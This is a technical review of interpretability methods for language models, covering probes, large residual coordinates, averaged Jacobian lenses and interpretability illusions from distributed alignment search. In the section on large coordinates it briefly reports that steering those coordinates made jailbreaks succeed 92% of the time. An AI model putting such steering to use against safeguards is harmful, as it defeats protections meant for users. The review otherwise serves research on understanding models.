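The first three rows are what we would expect if the top directions move the logits more. The next two rows show no such advantage, and the result in Qwen reversed at strength 20, with increases of 82% and 197,000%. Acharya and colleagues chose the strengths in the table after seeing the full range of results. Perplexity also measures the damage to unrelated text, so a small rise doesn't show that the concept was stored in that part of the vector.

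In six of eight models, classifiers identified parts of speech better from the top 10% of eigenvectors than from the bottom 10%, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. In the other two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, the bottom 10% did better, by 1.9 and 1.4 points. This reversal persisted when the cutoff was 5% or 20%. In Qwen3-4B, the top eigenvectors did better in English but not in Chinese, so the result also depends on the test language.

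In every model, both groups gave much lower accuracy than the full activation, which reached 78–86%. Syntactic information is therefore spread over many directions, with slightly more in the top ones, though not consistently. Repeating the analysis with the covariance of each layer's activations would test the claim the title suggests. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the result might differ.

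### A few very large coordinates

Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) argue in *Embracing Anisotropy* that the few enormous coordinates of the residual stream, which researchers often treat as a nuisance, have specific functions. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in every layer and tested the model on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

In Qwen3-8B, removing the most damaging coordinate for each subject reduced average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Removing the tenth most damaging coordinate lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points. In Gemma-2-2B, the largest drop was 14.6 points, from 56.5%.

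These drops are somewhat inflated because Roh and colleagues chose the most damaging of several thousand coordinates using the same 50 questions per subject that they used to measure the damage. In a second test, which avoids this problem, they ranked the coordinates by average magnitude on separate questions, without measuring any effect on the output. The top 100, less than 5% of the coordinates in either model, included 89% of the ten most damaging ones. Removing the top-ranked coordinate lowered scores by 11.4 points on average.

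Magnitude is therefore a good guide to which coordinates a model needs, as measured by setting them to zero, but a coordinate can have a large magnitude without varying much. The ranking averages a coordinate over the tokens of a question before taking its absolute value, so a coordinate that is always 1,000 would rank near the top with no variance. Zero ablation exaggerates the importance of such coordinates, as it did for h3 when its average was 1 and its standard deviation was 0.01.

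Normalisation adds to the damage from zeroing a large coordinate. If one coordinate has 90% of an activation's squared length, zeroing it leaves the activation about a third as long, and normalisation then roughly triples the other coordinates. Replacing the coordinate with its mean, or with its value from another question, while holding the normalisation denominator fixed would show how much of the damage comes from losing information.

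Some evidence suggests that the large coordinates respond to content. One coordinate in Gemma was most active on mathematical symbols and numbers, and another on biological terms such as "ATP". Jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests, succeeded 92% of the time when only the large coordinates were steered and 84% when all of them were. Steering only the large coordinates also gave better accuracy in 34 of the 57 exam subjects, but a result at least that favorable would occur about 9% of the time if each subject were decided by a coin toss.

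### Why an unregularised probe can point the wrong way

Unlike a variance measure, a probe ignores large variation unrelated to the property, but it can go wrong by relying on tiny variation. Emneby and colleagues explain why this happens in linear regression.

Express the activations in principal components, so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each weight has its own separate optimum. Let z be an input's coordinate along one component and f the value the probe should predict, both with an average of zero. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

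Σ(wz − f)² + λw²

The sum runs over n inputs, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n)

Without a penalty, the denominator is the variance of z. Even if z and f are unrelated, their covariance in a sample of size n is typically about σ_z σ_f / √n in magnitude, where σ_z and σ_f are their standard deviations. Dividing by σ_z² gives a typical weight of σ_f / (σ_z √n), so unrelated components tend to get larger weights the less they vary.

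For example, suppose there are 8,000 inputs and the target has a standard deviation of 1. A useful component has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target. A low-variance component has a standard deviation of 0.01 and only the covariance expected from noise, 0.00011. A high-variance component has a standard deviation of 160 and a correlation of only 0.02 with the target, which gives a covariance of 3.2.

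| Share of the probe's squared weight | Quiet | Useful | Loud |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| λ = 10⁴ | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| λ = 10¹⁰ | 0% | 9% | 91% |

With no penalty, the probe points 77° away from the useful component, even though the quiet component adds only about 0.01 to a typical prediction. A moderate penalty removes the quiet component from the probe. An enormous penalty makes the weights proportional to the covariances, so the loud component dominates the probe. Ridge regression therefore doesn't always favour high-variance components, but it can favour one that correlates only weakly with the target if its variance is large enough.

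### Two tests of the probes

Emneby and colleagues used a small transformer that other researchers had trained to predict symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. In this model, they could calculate the correct effect of every intervention. The best prediction depends on the probability of each state, so the probe had to read these three probabilities from the activation. The experiment covered every sequence of one to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise.

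The second model was Llama-2-7B. The probe predicted people's year of birth from the activation at the end of their name, using 8,000 prompts. The researchers tested each direction by swapping two people's birth decades, as described earlier.

For comparison, they also found directions with distributed alignment search (DAS). They trained ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one with the best intervention results. All losses in the table are mean squared errors. For the small transformer, each angle is the larger principal angle between two subspaces.

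| | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama, no penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

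In both models, the probe with the lowest prediction error had almost no effect when the researchers intervened along it. In Llama, the loss after the intervention was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The DAS direction had the largest effect but explained only 31% of the variation in birth year, compared with 75% for the ridge probe. Ranking these directions by decoding accuracy would reverse their ranking by intervention effect.

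The useful ridge direction in Llama had a variance of 3.8 and little overlap with the first principal component, whose variance was 25,570, about 6,700 times larger. The directions that worked had far more variance than the unregularised probe but far less than the first principal component.

The unregularised probe on Llama looks accurate mainly because these losses were measured on the data used to train it. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the prompts, its loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Testing on held-out prompts would have revealed this failure in Llama but not in the small transformer, where the unregularised probe's held-out loss was still about a tenth of the ridge probe's.

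The evidence from the small transformer has a different weakness. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. A variance that small may be little more than rounding error, and software that discards near-zero components might avoid much of the problem.

A combination of components could matter even if each one has no effect alone. To check, the researchers used DAS to search for a useful direction among the components with the largest weights. It found none among seven components with over 99.9% of the squared weight in the small transformer, or among 100 components in Llama. The Llama search was less complete because those 100 components had only 35% of the weight.

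Both intervention tests also change the activation only along the probe's weights. Haufe and colleagues showed that the matching activation pattern is the better direction for writing a property. The tests show that unregularised weights are poor directions to write along, but they don't rule out that the network uses the information the probe reads.

For regression without a penalty, the activation pattern is proportional to the covariances, which is also the direction ridge regression approaches as λ grows. In Llama, a very large penalty made the interventions less effective again, perhaps because of high-variance components like the one in the example. But the swap uses the same direction to read the difference between two people and to write it. Reading the difference with the probe, then adding the probe's activation pattern in proportion to that difference, would separate these two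 roles.

Emneby and colleagues note that they tested only one large model and that even the best interventions gave only partial control. They also note that their theory covers regression on continuous values, whereas most probes are classifiers. The theory shows why a probe without a penalty can fail, but it doesn't show that ridge regression will find the directions a network uses or that those directions have high variance. They recommend choosing the penalty by its effect under intervention, so the activations alone are not enough to tune the probe.

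### Decoding a concept the model never learned

A probe can also fail on new data with the same correlations as its training data. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to recognise skin diseases, including melanoma. They then tested it on images after adding a picture of a microscope lens, an artefact absent from its training data.

As the lens was added to more of the melanoma images, its correlation with melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The probe's score for the lens also rose, to as much as 12% of the total for all concepts. This happened even though the classifier hadn't changed, because the classifier responded to melanoma and melanoma increasingly predicted the lens.

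Their alternative estimates how much of a layer's variance each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis, and assigns any shared variance to the strongest contributor. In the last two layers, the lens's share was less than 1%. When they trained other classifiers on images in which the lens did predict melanoma, the lens accounted for up to 43% of the total for all concepts in the final output.

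This is a good argument for accounting for correlated concepts, but a weaker one for variance as a measure of use. The lens also explained variance in the early layers of the classifier that never relied on it, because it was visible in the images. Variance was informative near the output, where little computation remains that could discard the concept. In the middle of a network, we would still need an intervention to test whether later layers use the concept.

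### When activations cannot fix the sign of an effect

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that some questions about interventions have no answer in the activations, however good the score. In their simplest example, two coordinates are equal on every natural input and the output is

y = x2

A regression on x1 predicts that raising x1 by 1 will raise y by 1. In fact, raising x1 alone does nothing. Now consider a whole family of networks:

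y = x2 + c(x1 − x2)

Since x1 and x2 are equal on natural inputs, the last term is always zero there, and every network in the family produces the same activations and outputs. But raising x1 alone by 1 changes y by c, which could be 5 in one network and −5 in another. Any correlation, probe or variance score computed from the natural data is the same for all these networks, so we can't use it to determine even the sign of the effect.

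The general proof works the same way. The differences between observed activations span a subspace V. If we add to the network a linear function that is zero on V, every observed output changes by the same constant, which we can subtract. But if the average intervention has a component outside V, the added function can shift its predicted effect by any amount. Natural data then don't constrain the effect at all, provided that we allow all these functions as possible networks.

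That condition matters because knowing the architecture or weights can rule most of them out. If the weights are available, one backward pass per prompt gives the actual gradient. The theorem is about what researchers can infer from activations and outputs, not about any randomness in the model.

The proof also depends on which activations the researchers observed. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, which left at most 11 prompts in each evaluation group. The differences within a group spanned at most ten dimensions, so almost all of a typical steering vector lay outside V. A larger and more varied sample could span the whole space, and the proof would then no longer apply. Even then, two curved functions can agree at every observed point but have different slopes there.

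Guo and colleagues compared regressions and gradients for SAE features in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. They first used a statistical importance score to select features associated with the output. For a typical selected feature, the average gradient was only 3–5% of the slope the regression implied.

They traced the gap to three causes. First, a regression fits a slope across different prompts, which may not match the local slope if the response is curved. Second, a feature varies together with other parts of the activation on natural inputs, whereas steering changes only the feature. Third, in ablation only, the size of the change varies between prompts and may be related to the model's sensitivity on each one.

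Gradients correctly predicted the sign of the change from ablating a single feature in 91–97% of cases with a nonzero effect, compared with 17–35% for the regression. The regression did worse than guessing partly because a prediction of zero counted as wrong. It used only the last token's activation, so it predicted no change for features active only on earlier tokens. It would do better with access to those tokens, but in a further analysis, regressions on activations averaged over all positions still overstated the effects.

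Gradients are nearly guaranteed to predict the effects of small pushes, since a gradient is the limit of the effect per unit of push as the push shrinks. Their advantage in ablations is more informative, but it doesn't extend to every intervention. When Guo and colleagues steered features to five times their maximum natural activation, the measured effect per unit differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most features. For interventions that large, researchers have to measure the effect directly.

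## What an averaged Jacobian keeps and what it cancels

Gradients predict the effects of small changes to an activation well, but each gradient is specific to one activation in one prompt. To rank directions for a whole model, researchers average over many prompts, and two common ways of averaging can give opposite rankings.

### Mean response and mean squared response

Suppose a one-unit push along v1 raises an output by 10 in one context and lowers it by 10 in another. A push along v2 raises the output by 1 in both.

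| | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Response in the first context | +10 | +1 |
| Response in the second context | −10 | +1 |
| Mean response | 0 | 1 |
| Mean squared response | 100 | 1 |

The mean response ranks v2 first and gives v1 a score of zero. The mean squared response ranks v1 first, by a factor of 100. The two measures are related by

mean squared response = (mean response)² + variance of the response

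The mean square of an effect equals its squared mean plus its variance, which gives 100 = 0 + 100 for v1 and 1 = 1 + 0 for v2. The mean therefore drops the part of an effect that varies across contexts, while the mean square includes it.

Both measures are called the "Jacobian lens". Anthropic's J-lens averages the Jacobians themselves, whereas Saini and colleagues, who measure differences between images, average J′J. Squaring suits their purpose because a change to an image can be visible whether it raises or lowers the encoder's outputs. In one check, they altered images in 153 ways that all produced the same pixel error. The change within their subspace predicted the order of the resulting changes in the encoder's output far better than the full change in activation did.

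It is also possible not to average at all, as with the detached Jacobian of Golden, which describes only one input.

*REVEAL* (2026), which uses the J-lens to study AI agents, points out that averaging Jacobians to the final residual stream differs from averaging the slopes of the logits, because the effect of normalisation depends on the context. Suppose a push moves the final residual stream towards a token's unembedding vector by 3 in a context where the stream has length 30, and away from it by 1 where the stream has length 5. The mean is +1, so the J-lens associates the push with the token. If the change in the stream is perpendicular to the stream in both contexts, normalisation divides these responses by 30 and 5, up to a constant. They become +0.1 and −0.2, so on average the push lowers the token's logit.

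### Magnitude and coherence

Ostrow and colleagues (October 2026) explain which directions survive the J-lens's averaging. They consider how a push at one token changes the final layer at later tokens, and call the distance between the two tokens the lag. The strength of a direction in the lens, meaning the length of its mean response, is a product of three factors:

strength = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

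- Magnitude is the average length of the response over all contexts and lags.
- Lag coherence measures how far the responses at different lags agree. For each context, we average the response vectors over the lags and take the length of the result. The average of these lengths, divided by the magnitude, is the lag coherence.
- Context coherence is the length of the overall mean response divided by the average length from the previous step.

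For example, suppose a push changes an output by +4 and +2 at the next two tokens in one context, and by −3 and +1 in another. The magnitude, averaged over all four changes, is 2.5. Averaging over lags gives +3 in the first context and −1 in the second. The absolute values of these averages have a mean of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall mean is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The product 2.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 equals the overall mean of 1.

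The formula holds for any network because each denominator cancels the previous numerator, so it divides up the lens's strength but is not a finding about language models. The split between the two coherences also depends on averaging over lags before averaging over contexts.

Each singular vector of the mean Jacobian is the direction of greatest strength among those perpendicular to the previous ones. A token's J-lens vector is a weighted sum of these singular vectors. Each weight is the singular value times the dot product of the corresponding output direction with the token's unembedding vector. J-lens vectors therefore also tend to lie along coherent directions.

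The mean Jacobian can be quite unlike the Jacobians it averages. If one context has sensitivities of 4 and 1 along two directions and another has 1 and 4, the mean is 2.5 along both, which hides the fact that each context is much more sensitive to one direction than the other. Ostrow and colleagues computed 768 Jacobians in each of four language models, on texts that included news, code, poetry and recipes. In two-dimensional plots, the mean's singular values and singular vectors were separate from those of the individual Jacobians. This is a good reason not to assume that the J-lens shows what happens in a typical prompt.

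None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary, so a selected direction can carry any share of the variance. The proof uses two directions with responses of equal length. The first response is always the same, while the second changes sign between contexts and from one token to the next, so the mean Jacobian keeps only the first direction. If the activations have a variance of 0.01 along the first direction and 1 along the second, the selected direction has about 1% of the variance. Swapping the two variances gives it about 99% without changing any Jacobian.

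### Tests on a process with known hidden states

To test the theory, Ostrow and colleagues generated sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose hidden states determine the visible symbols. Their model has three independent hidden states, each a position on a ring. At each step, a state either follows its usual motion, with a probability called its persistence, or jumps to a random position. Only about a fifth of the tokens reveal the states, and the rest are blank, so a good predictor has to retain information from the last revealing token.

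The researchers applied the lens to a Bayes filter, which is the best possible predictor, and to two-layer transformers with a 128-dimensional residual stream. They ran three experiments, each varying one factor, and trained eight transformers for each.

| What differs between the states | Values | Predicted factor |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 | Magnitude 0.82, 1.23, 1.50 |
| Rotation per step | 0°, 90°, 180° | Lag coherence 1, 0.35, 0.24 |
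| How often the token shows the opposite state | 0%, 12.5%, 50% | Context coherence 1, 0.75, 0 |

In the first experiment, the lens ranked the states by persistence in every transformer. In the second, a state that makes a half turn at each step was predicted to rank last because its effects alternate. Seeing it in the north makes south more likely at the next step and north more likely at the step after that. The predicted order appeared in every transformer at the embedding layer, and in all but one between the two layers.

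In the third experiment, the preceding token contains a key that indicates whether the displayed state is inverted. The state is inverted half the time, so the same symbol is evidence for one state in half the contexts and for the opposite state in the others. This repeats the v1 case in a working predictor. The Bayes filter uses this symbol as much as the other two, yet the mean Jacobian gives it a strength of zero.

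In the transformers, the states again ranked in the predicted order, but the results were noisier. Context coherence for the state with 50% inversion was far above zero, which Ostrow and colleagues take as a sign that transformers tend to process information in the same way across contexts. For the coherence between the two layers, another possible reason is that the first layer has already undone the inversion, so the second can treat every context alike. Some lens directions also matched other variables, such as the key or whether the token was blank.

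A stricter test is to predict when two states swap ranks. One state rotates and has a persistence of 0.95, while the other stays still and has an adjustable persistence. For a rotation of 90° per step, the formula predicts that the still state ranks first once its persistence exceeds 0.65, even when it is much less persistent than the rotating state. For a rotation of 180° per step, the threshold is 0.58.

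The Bayes filter matched these predictions almost perfectly. In 220 transformers, the crossing differed from the prediction by up to about 0.07, in opposite directions at the two layers. This is fairly good agreement, since the formula was derived for the filter's probabilities and the transformers' lens measures logits. However, Ostrow and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the theory only on easy artificial tasks.

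They also built lenses that favour fast-changing features by multiplying the response at lag τ by e^(−iωτ) before averaging, where ω is a chosen frequency. The ordinary lens has ω = 0. With ω = π, the multipliers alternate between −1 and +1, so the responses +4, −4, +4, −4 add up instead of cancelling. In the experiment with rotating states, each lens gave the most weight to states whose rotation matched its frequency, although the published curves come from one training run. A high-frequency lens might bring out syntax, which changes from word to word, but this needs testing on a real language model.

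The theory may also partly explain a result in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, where the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens's top word was "orange" at several layers. Ostrow and colleagues attribute this to lag coherence, since the fruit stays relevant at every token. That explanation is incomplete because lag coherence describes how long the effect of one push stays the same, not how long the model keeps a concept active.

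### The least-squares account

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain the J-lens differently. They treat the average of the current and future final-layer activations as a function f of the current activation h, and look for the matrix W that predicts f(h) from h with the smallest squared error. The answer is the usual regression slope:

W = (covariance of f(h) with h) × (covariance of h)⁻¹

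Suppose f maps an activation h to a later activation. If h is Gaussian, then by Stein's lemma the average Jacobian of f equals the coefficient matrix of the best linear predictor of f(h) from h, in the least-squares sense. On this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of what the model will represent later.

A function of one variable shows both the result and its weakness. Let f(h) = h³, with slope 3h². If h is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the average slope and the regression slope are both 3. If 1% of the values instead come from a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, the average slope rises to 6 and the regression slope to 152, because the few large values dominate the squared error.

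Ostrow and colleagues object because activations in transformers are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues account for this with an exact formula for the gap between the two slopes, which depends on how the output covaries with departures from a Gaussian density. The gap is zero if the activations are Gaussian or f is linear.

They found that in Qwen3-8B, the errors from both causes get smaller in layers closer to the output, which could explain why the J-lens is hard to read in early layers. Their formula for the total error is less convincing because it adds the squared difference between the slopes to a squared prediction error, which has different units. Storing the activations on a larger scale would change the first term but not the second. Weighting the slope difference by the covariance of the activations would fix this.

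Even if the activations were perfectly Gaussian, the regression slope could differ from the average Jacobian, because the final layer depends on the activations at other tokens as well as on h. Suppose the output equals a number z stored at an earlier token, and h has a correlation of 0.8 with z. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the regression slope of the output on h is 0.8. But changing h does not change the output, so the network's Jacobian with respect to h is zero. Stein's lemma applies to the function that predicts the output from h alone, and the slope of that function does not measure the effect of changing h.

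### Why the tuned lens skips ahead

The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output from an intermediate activation, so it uses correlations of this kind. On the question about the colour of Mars, where the J-lens shows "color", "Mars" and then "red", the tuned lens gives "red" from 38% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. On a protein sequence, it gives the next letter instead of the protein's function. The intermediate concepts sometimes appear lower in its list, but it found almost none of them in two sets of prompts where the next token, a full stop or a line break, had little to do with the concept.

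Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned, suggests that when a model's activation represents basketball, a regression finds whatever the final layer usually contains in such cases, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. In this explanation, a Jacobian shows what the activation contains now because it measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that extra processing.

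This is only part of the explanation, because a small push still passes through every later layer. If the model is about to convert "Mars" into "red", pushing it towards "Mars" may well raise "red" too. Averaging over contexts removes this effect. Suppose ten prompts each ask a different question about Mars, and in each one a push along the Mars direction raises the logit of "Mars" by 1 and the logit of the answer by 5.

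| Response to the push | "Mars" | Each answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt with that answer | 1 | 5 |
| Mean over ten prompts | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean square over ten prompts | 1 | 2.5 |

A lens built from any one of these prompts would go straight to the answer, as the tuned lens does. The mean ranks "Mars" first because the effect on "Mars" is the only one the ten prompts share, while the mean square still ranks the answers higher.

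In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage at predicting the output comes from a constant vector that it adds regardless of the activation. Its learned matrix is close to the identity in those layers.

The tuned lens uses regression and the J-lens uses slopes, but they also differ in which tokens they cover, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The tuned lens is trained on the output at the current token, whereas the J-lens also covers later tokens. Fitting a least-squares map to the same future activations, on the same prompts, would separate the two differences.

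### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the J-lens on Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged the Jacobian over 25 prompts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four tokens of each prompt, which had unusually large activations.

The replication had mixed results. The lens worked on prompts that mix languages and prompts with typing errors. Swapping J-lens vectors had a weak positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. Instructing the model to think of a concept was moderately successful at making that concept appear in the lens. The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

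On the two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept changed the answer a little, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. In Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network. Nanda suspects that the questions given to Qwen were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be related by a simple shift. Swapping "France" would then indirectly swap "Paris". So the replication supports the J-lens as a way to read concepts, but gives little evidence that it finds the intermediate steps of a calculation.

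Qwen's vocabulary includes some whole Chinese phrases as single tokens, and the team found that phrases such as "what does it mean" appeared in the lens output for ambiguous sentences, including crossword clues and lines of poetry. Steering against these vectors made Qwen less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. Nanda describes this new finding as preliminary.

*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the J-lens scored worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Correcting both lenses for token frequency did not change this. GPT-2 is a small, old model that probably computes few intermediate concepts of the kind found in Claude, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

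### How much averaging is necessary

Anthropic's standard recipe uses 1,000 prompts and takes one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, puts the time for GPT-2 Medium at about 6.7 hours on one GPU. Fewer prompts may be enough. In Sonnet 4.5, a lens built from ten prompts found more intermediate concepts than either the logit lens or the tuned lens, and more prompts helped only modestly. Nanda calls even a one-prompt lens "pretty respectable".

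This is surprising if the average has to cancel large effects. In the example with v1 and v2, if each new context is equally likely to give a response of +10 or −10 along v1, the mean response typically has a magnitude of about 3.2 after ten contexts and 0.3 after a thousand. So after ten contexts, v1 would usually still outrank v2.

At least two things could explain why the J-lens needs so few prompts. Each prompt of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions, so even a one-prompt lens averages over many situations. Context-specific effects may also be spread over so many directions that none is as strong as v1. One could distinguish these explanations by building lenses from single pairs of positions and checking whether they still find the intermediate concepts.

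The choice of texts also seems to matter little. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) uses the J-lens to score how well a model's knowledge supports its answers. Building the lens from different texts hardly changed the ranking of these scores, with correlations of 0.964–0.990. Replacing the lens with raw activations or principal components lowered the correlation to 0.373–0.780.

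Including every pair of positions may even be harmful. Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B and found that a small share of pairs held most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a token to itself or a close neighbour. Others involved a few special tokens that influenced many later tokens or were influenced by many earlier ones. The researchers then built lenses from only the largest Jacobians and counted the combinations of layer and token at which an expected concept appeared among the top ten words.

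| Pairs included in the average | Average count over six tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Largest 50% | 18.6 |
| Largest 20% | 22.1 |
| Largest 10% | 22.0 |
| Largest 1% | 16.5 |
| Only each token's effect on itself | 17.1 |
| Only effects on later tokens | 15.0 |

Keeping the largest 20% raised the count by 18%, with the largest gain on the multilingual prompts. On two-step questions, the count fell slightly, from 16.6 to 16.4. A higher count doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate lens, because the test did not measure how often unrelated concepts appeared. Yan and colleagues describe the work as unfinished.

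The last two rows also complicate the explanation in Nanda's review that most of the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in Sonnet 4.5 comes from its use of later tokens. In Qwen3-8B, leaving out the later tokens did less harm than leaving out the current one.

### What the average removes

The J-lens removes or weakens any effect that depends on context. In an example from Ostrow and colleagues, the instruction "today is opposite day" reverses the effect of many concepts, so averaging over prompts with and without it would cancel part of those effects. Averaging also weakens features whose effect alternates from word to word, and links between a concept and the answer to one particular question.

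Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic want to remove these effects. They argue that the Jacobian of a single prompt "conflates two kinds of structure": the model's general tendency to put a concept into words and its use of the concept in that prompt. Finding out which concepts a model is representing requires the first. If the vector for "Mars" also reflected how the model used the concept in the current prompt, its meaning would change from prompt to prompt, and nobody could compare its readouts.

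This is a good argument for using the mean to name concepts, but a poor one for using it to rank all the directions that affect behaviour. Suppose a direction has a response of 100 in one context out of a thousand and 0 in the others. Its mean response is 0.1 and its mean squared response is 10. A direction with a response of 1 in every context scores 1 on both measures, which is ten times the first direction's mean but only a tenth of its mean square. The mean square is therefore better for finding behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger, although neither measure can find the direction if the trigger never occurs in the sample.

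Researchers could report both the mean squared response and the square of the mean response. The difference between them is the variance of the response, which shows how much the average has cancelled. Anthropic's published procedure already computes a separate Jacobian for each source token before averaging, so measuring the variation between contexts would need no extra backward passes. Measuring the cancellation between later tokens would need extra passes, because each backward pass returns only the sum of the effects on all of them.

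## Can an intervention create an effect the model does not normally have?

An intervention can produce an effect through a pathway that no natural input activates. This is the opposite of the error caused by averaging Jacobians, which can hide effects that a model has. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is especially prone to producing artificial effects because it accepts any direction whose swaps produce the right answers.

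### A swap through a silent neuron

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate the problem with three hidden neurons. For an input x, the activation is h = (x, 0, x) and the output is

y = h3 + 2 h2

The network therefore copies its input to its output through h3 alone. h1 also contains x, but the output does not depend on h1. h2 is zero on every natural input, though changing it could affect the output.

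Suppose we swap values from the run on input 3, where the activation is (3, 0, 3), into the run on input 1, where it is (1, 0, 1). Swapping h3 gives (1, 0, 3), so y = 3. If we instead swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, the coordinates along v are 3/√2 and 1/√2, so the swap adds √2 v = (1, 1, 0). The new activation is (2, 1, 1), and y is again 3.

The second swap doesn't touch h3. It takes the difference between the inputs from h1 and writes half of it to h2, which the output doubles. Swapping h1 or h2 alone would leave y at 1. Makelov and colleagues call h1 "causally disconnected", h2 "dormant", and the effect of combining them an interpretability illusion. A score based only on the output would be the same for v and h3.

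### The same effect in GPT-2

They looked for this effect in a language model, GPT-2 Small, using the name task, in which the model has to track which of two names came first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write this information to the residual stream, and heads in later layers use it to copy the right name. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little.

They used DAS to train one direction in the hidden activations of that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then removed part of each direction and swapped activations along what was left. In the MLP, they removed the part that has no effect on anything later. The MLP's output matrix reduces 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no such effect. No part of the residual stream is completely disconnected, so there they removed the part that the three main name-copying heads don't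 read.

The table shows how much each swap reduced the right name's average logit lead over the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| Swap | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a component that the output matrix discards. Swapping the MLP's whole activation even slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. The residual stream direction kept nearly all its effect, and it had a cosine of 0.78 with the gradient of the name-copying heads' attention.

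The second case was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each pair of facts, the researchers trained a direction that changed the model's answer, for example making it complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". These directions also stopped working without their disconnected parts. This may explain why ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In a range of middle layers, Makelov and colleagues could closely imitate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, and this intervention also depended on the direction's disconnected part. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

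### Whether the direction is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, object that even h3 fails the test in the three-neuron network. Removing the disconnected part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which they calculate keeps only 20% of the effect.

That figure comes from using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the vector has the full effect. But so does the supposedly illusory direction when it is treated the same way. This network has only one output, so removing the disconnected part of a vector always leaves the same direction, (0, 2, 1). The test therefore can't distinguish the two cases in the example meant to illustrate it. It is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain.

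A second objection is that the MLP swap had a large effect for a single direction, even though it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues interpret that low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. However, the average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. The swap reduced that difference by 46.7%, which lowers the odds to roughly 6 to 1.

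They also point out that each direction for factual recall was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so training may simply have found a direction that returns the source's answer. This criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, where the test used new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

Their most fundamental point is that a layer has no uniquely correct set of directions. Let g1 = (h1 + h2)/√2 and g2 = (h2 − h1)/√2. The output is then

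y = √2 g1 + √2 g2 + h3

On natural inputs, these three terms are x, −x and x. In these coordinates, the "illusory" direction g1 carries the input to the output at full strength, and g2 cancels it. Both sides accept that the two descriptions agree for every possible activation, so no experiment on this layer could show that one is right and the other wrong.

Wu and colleagues consider a direction to be used by the model if swapping natural values along it changes the output as the proposed algorithm predicts. Makelov and colleagues also require that the information reach the output through that direction when nobody intervenes. They acknowledge that two subspaces in the MLP could carry the name order and cancel each other out, but they consider it unlikely that this happens in every MLP layer between two communicating components.

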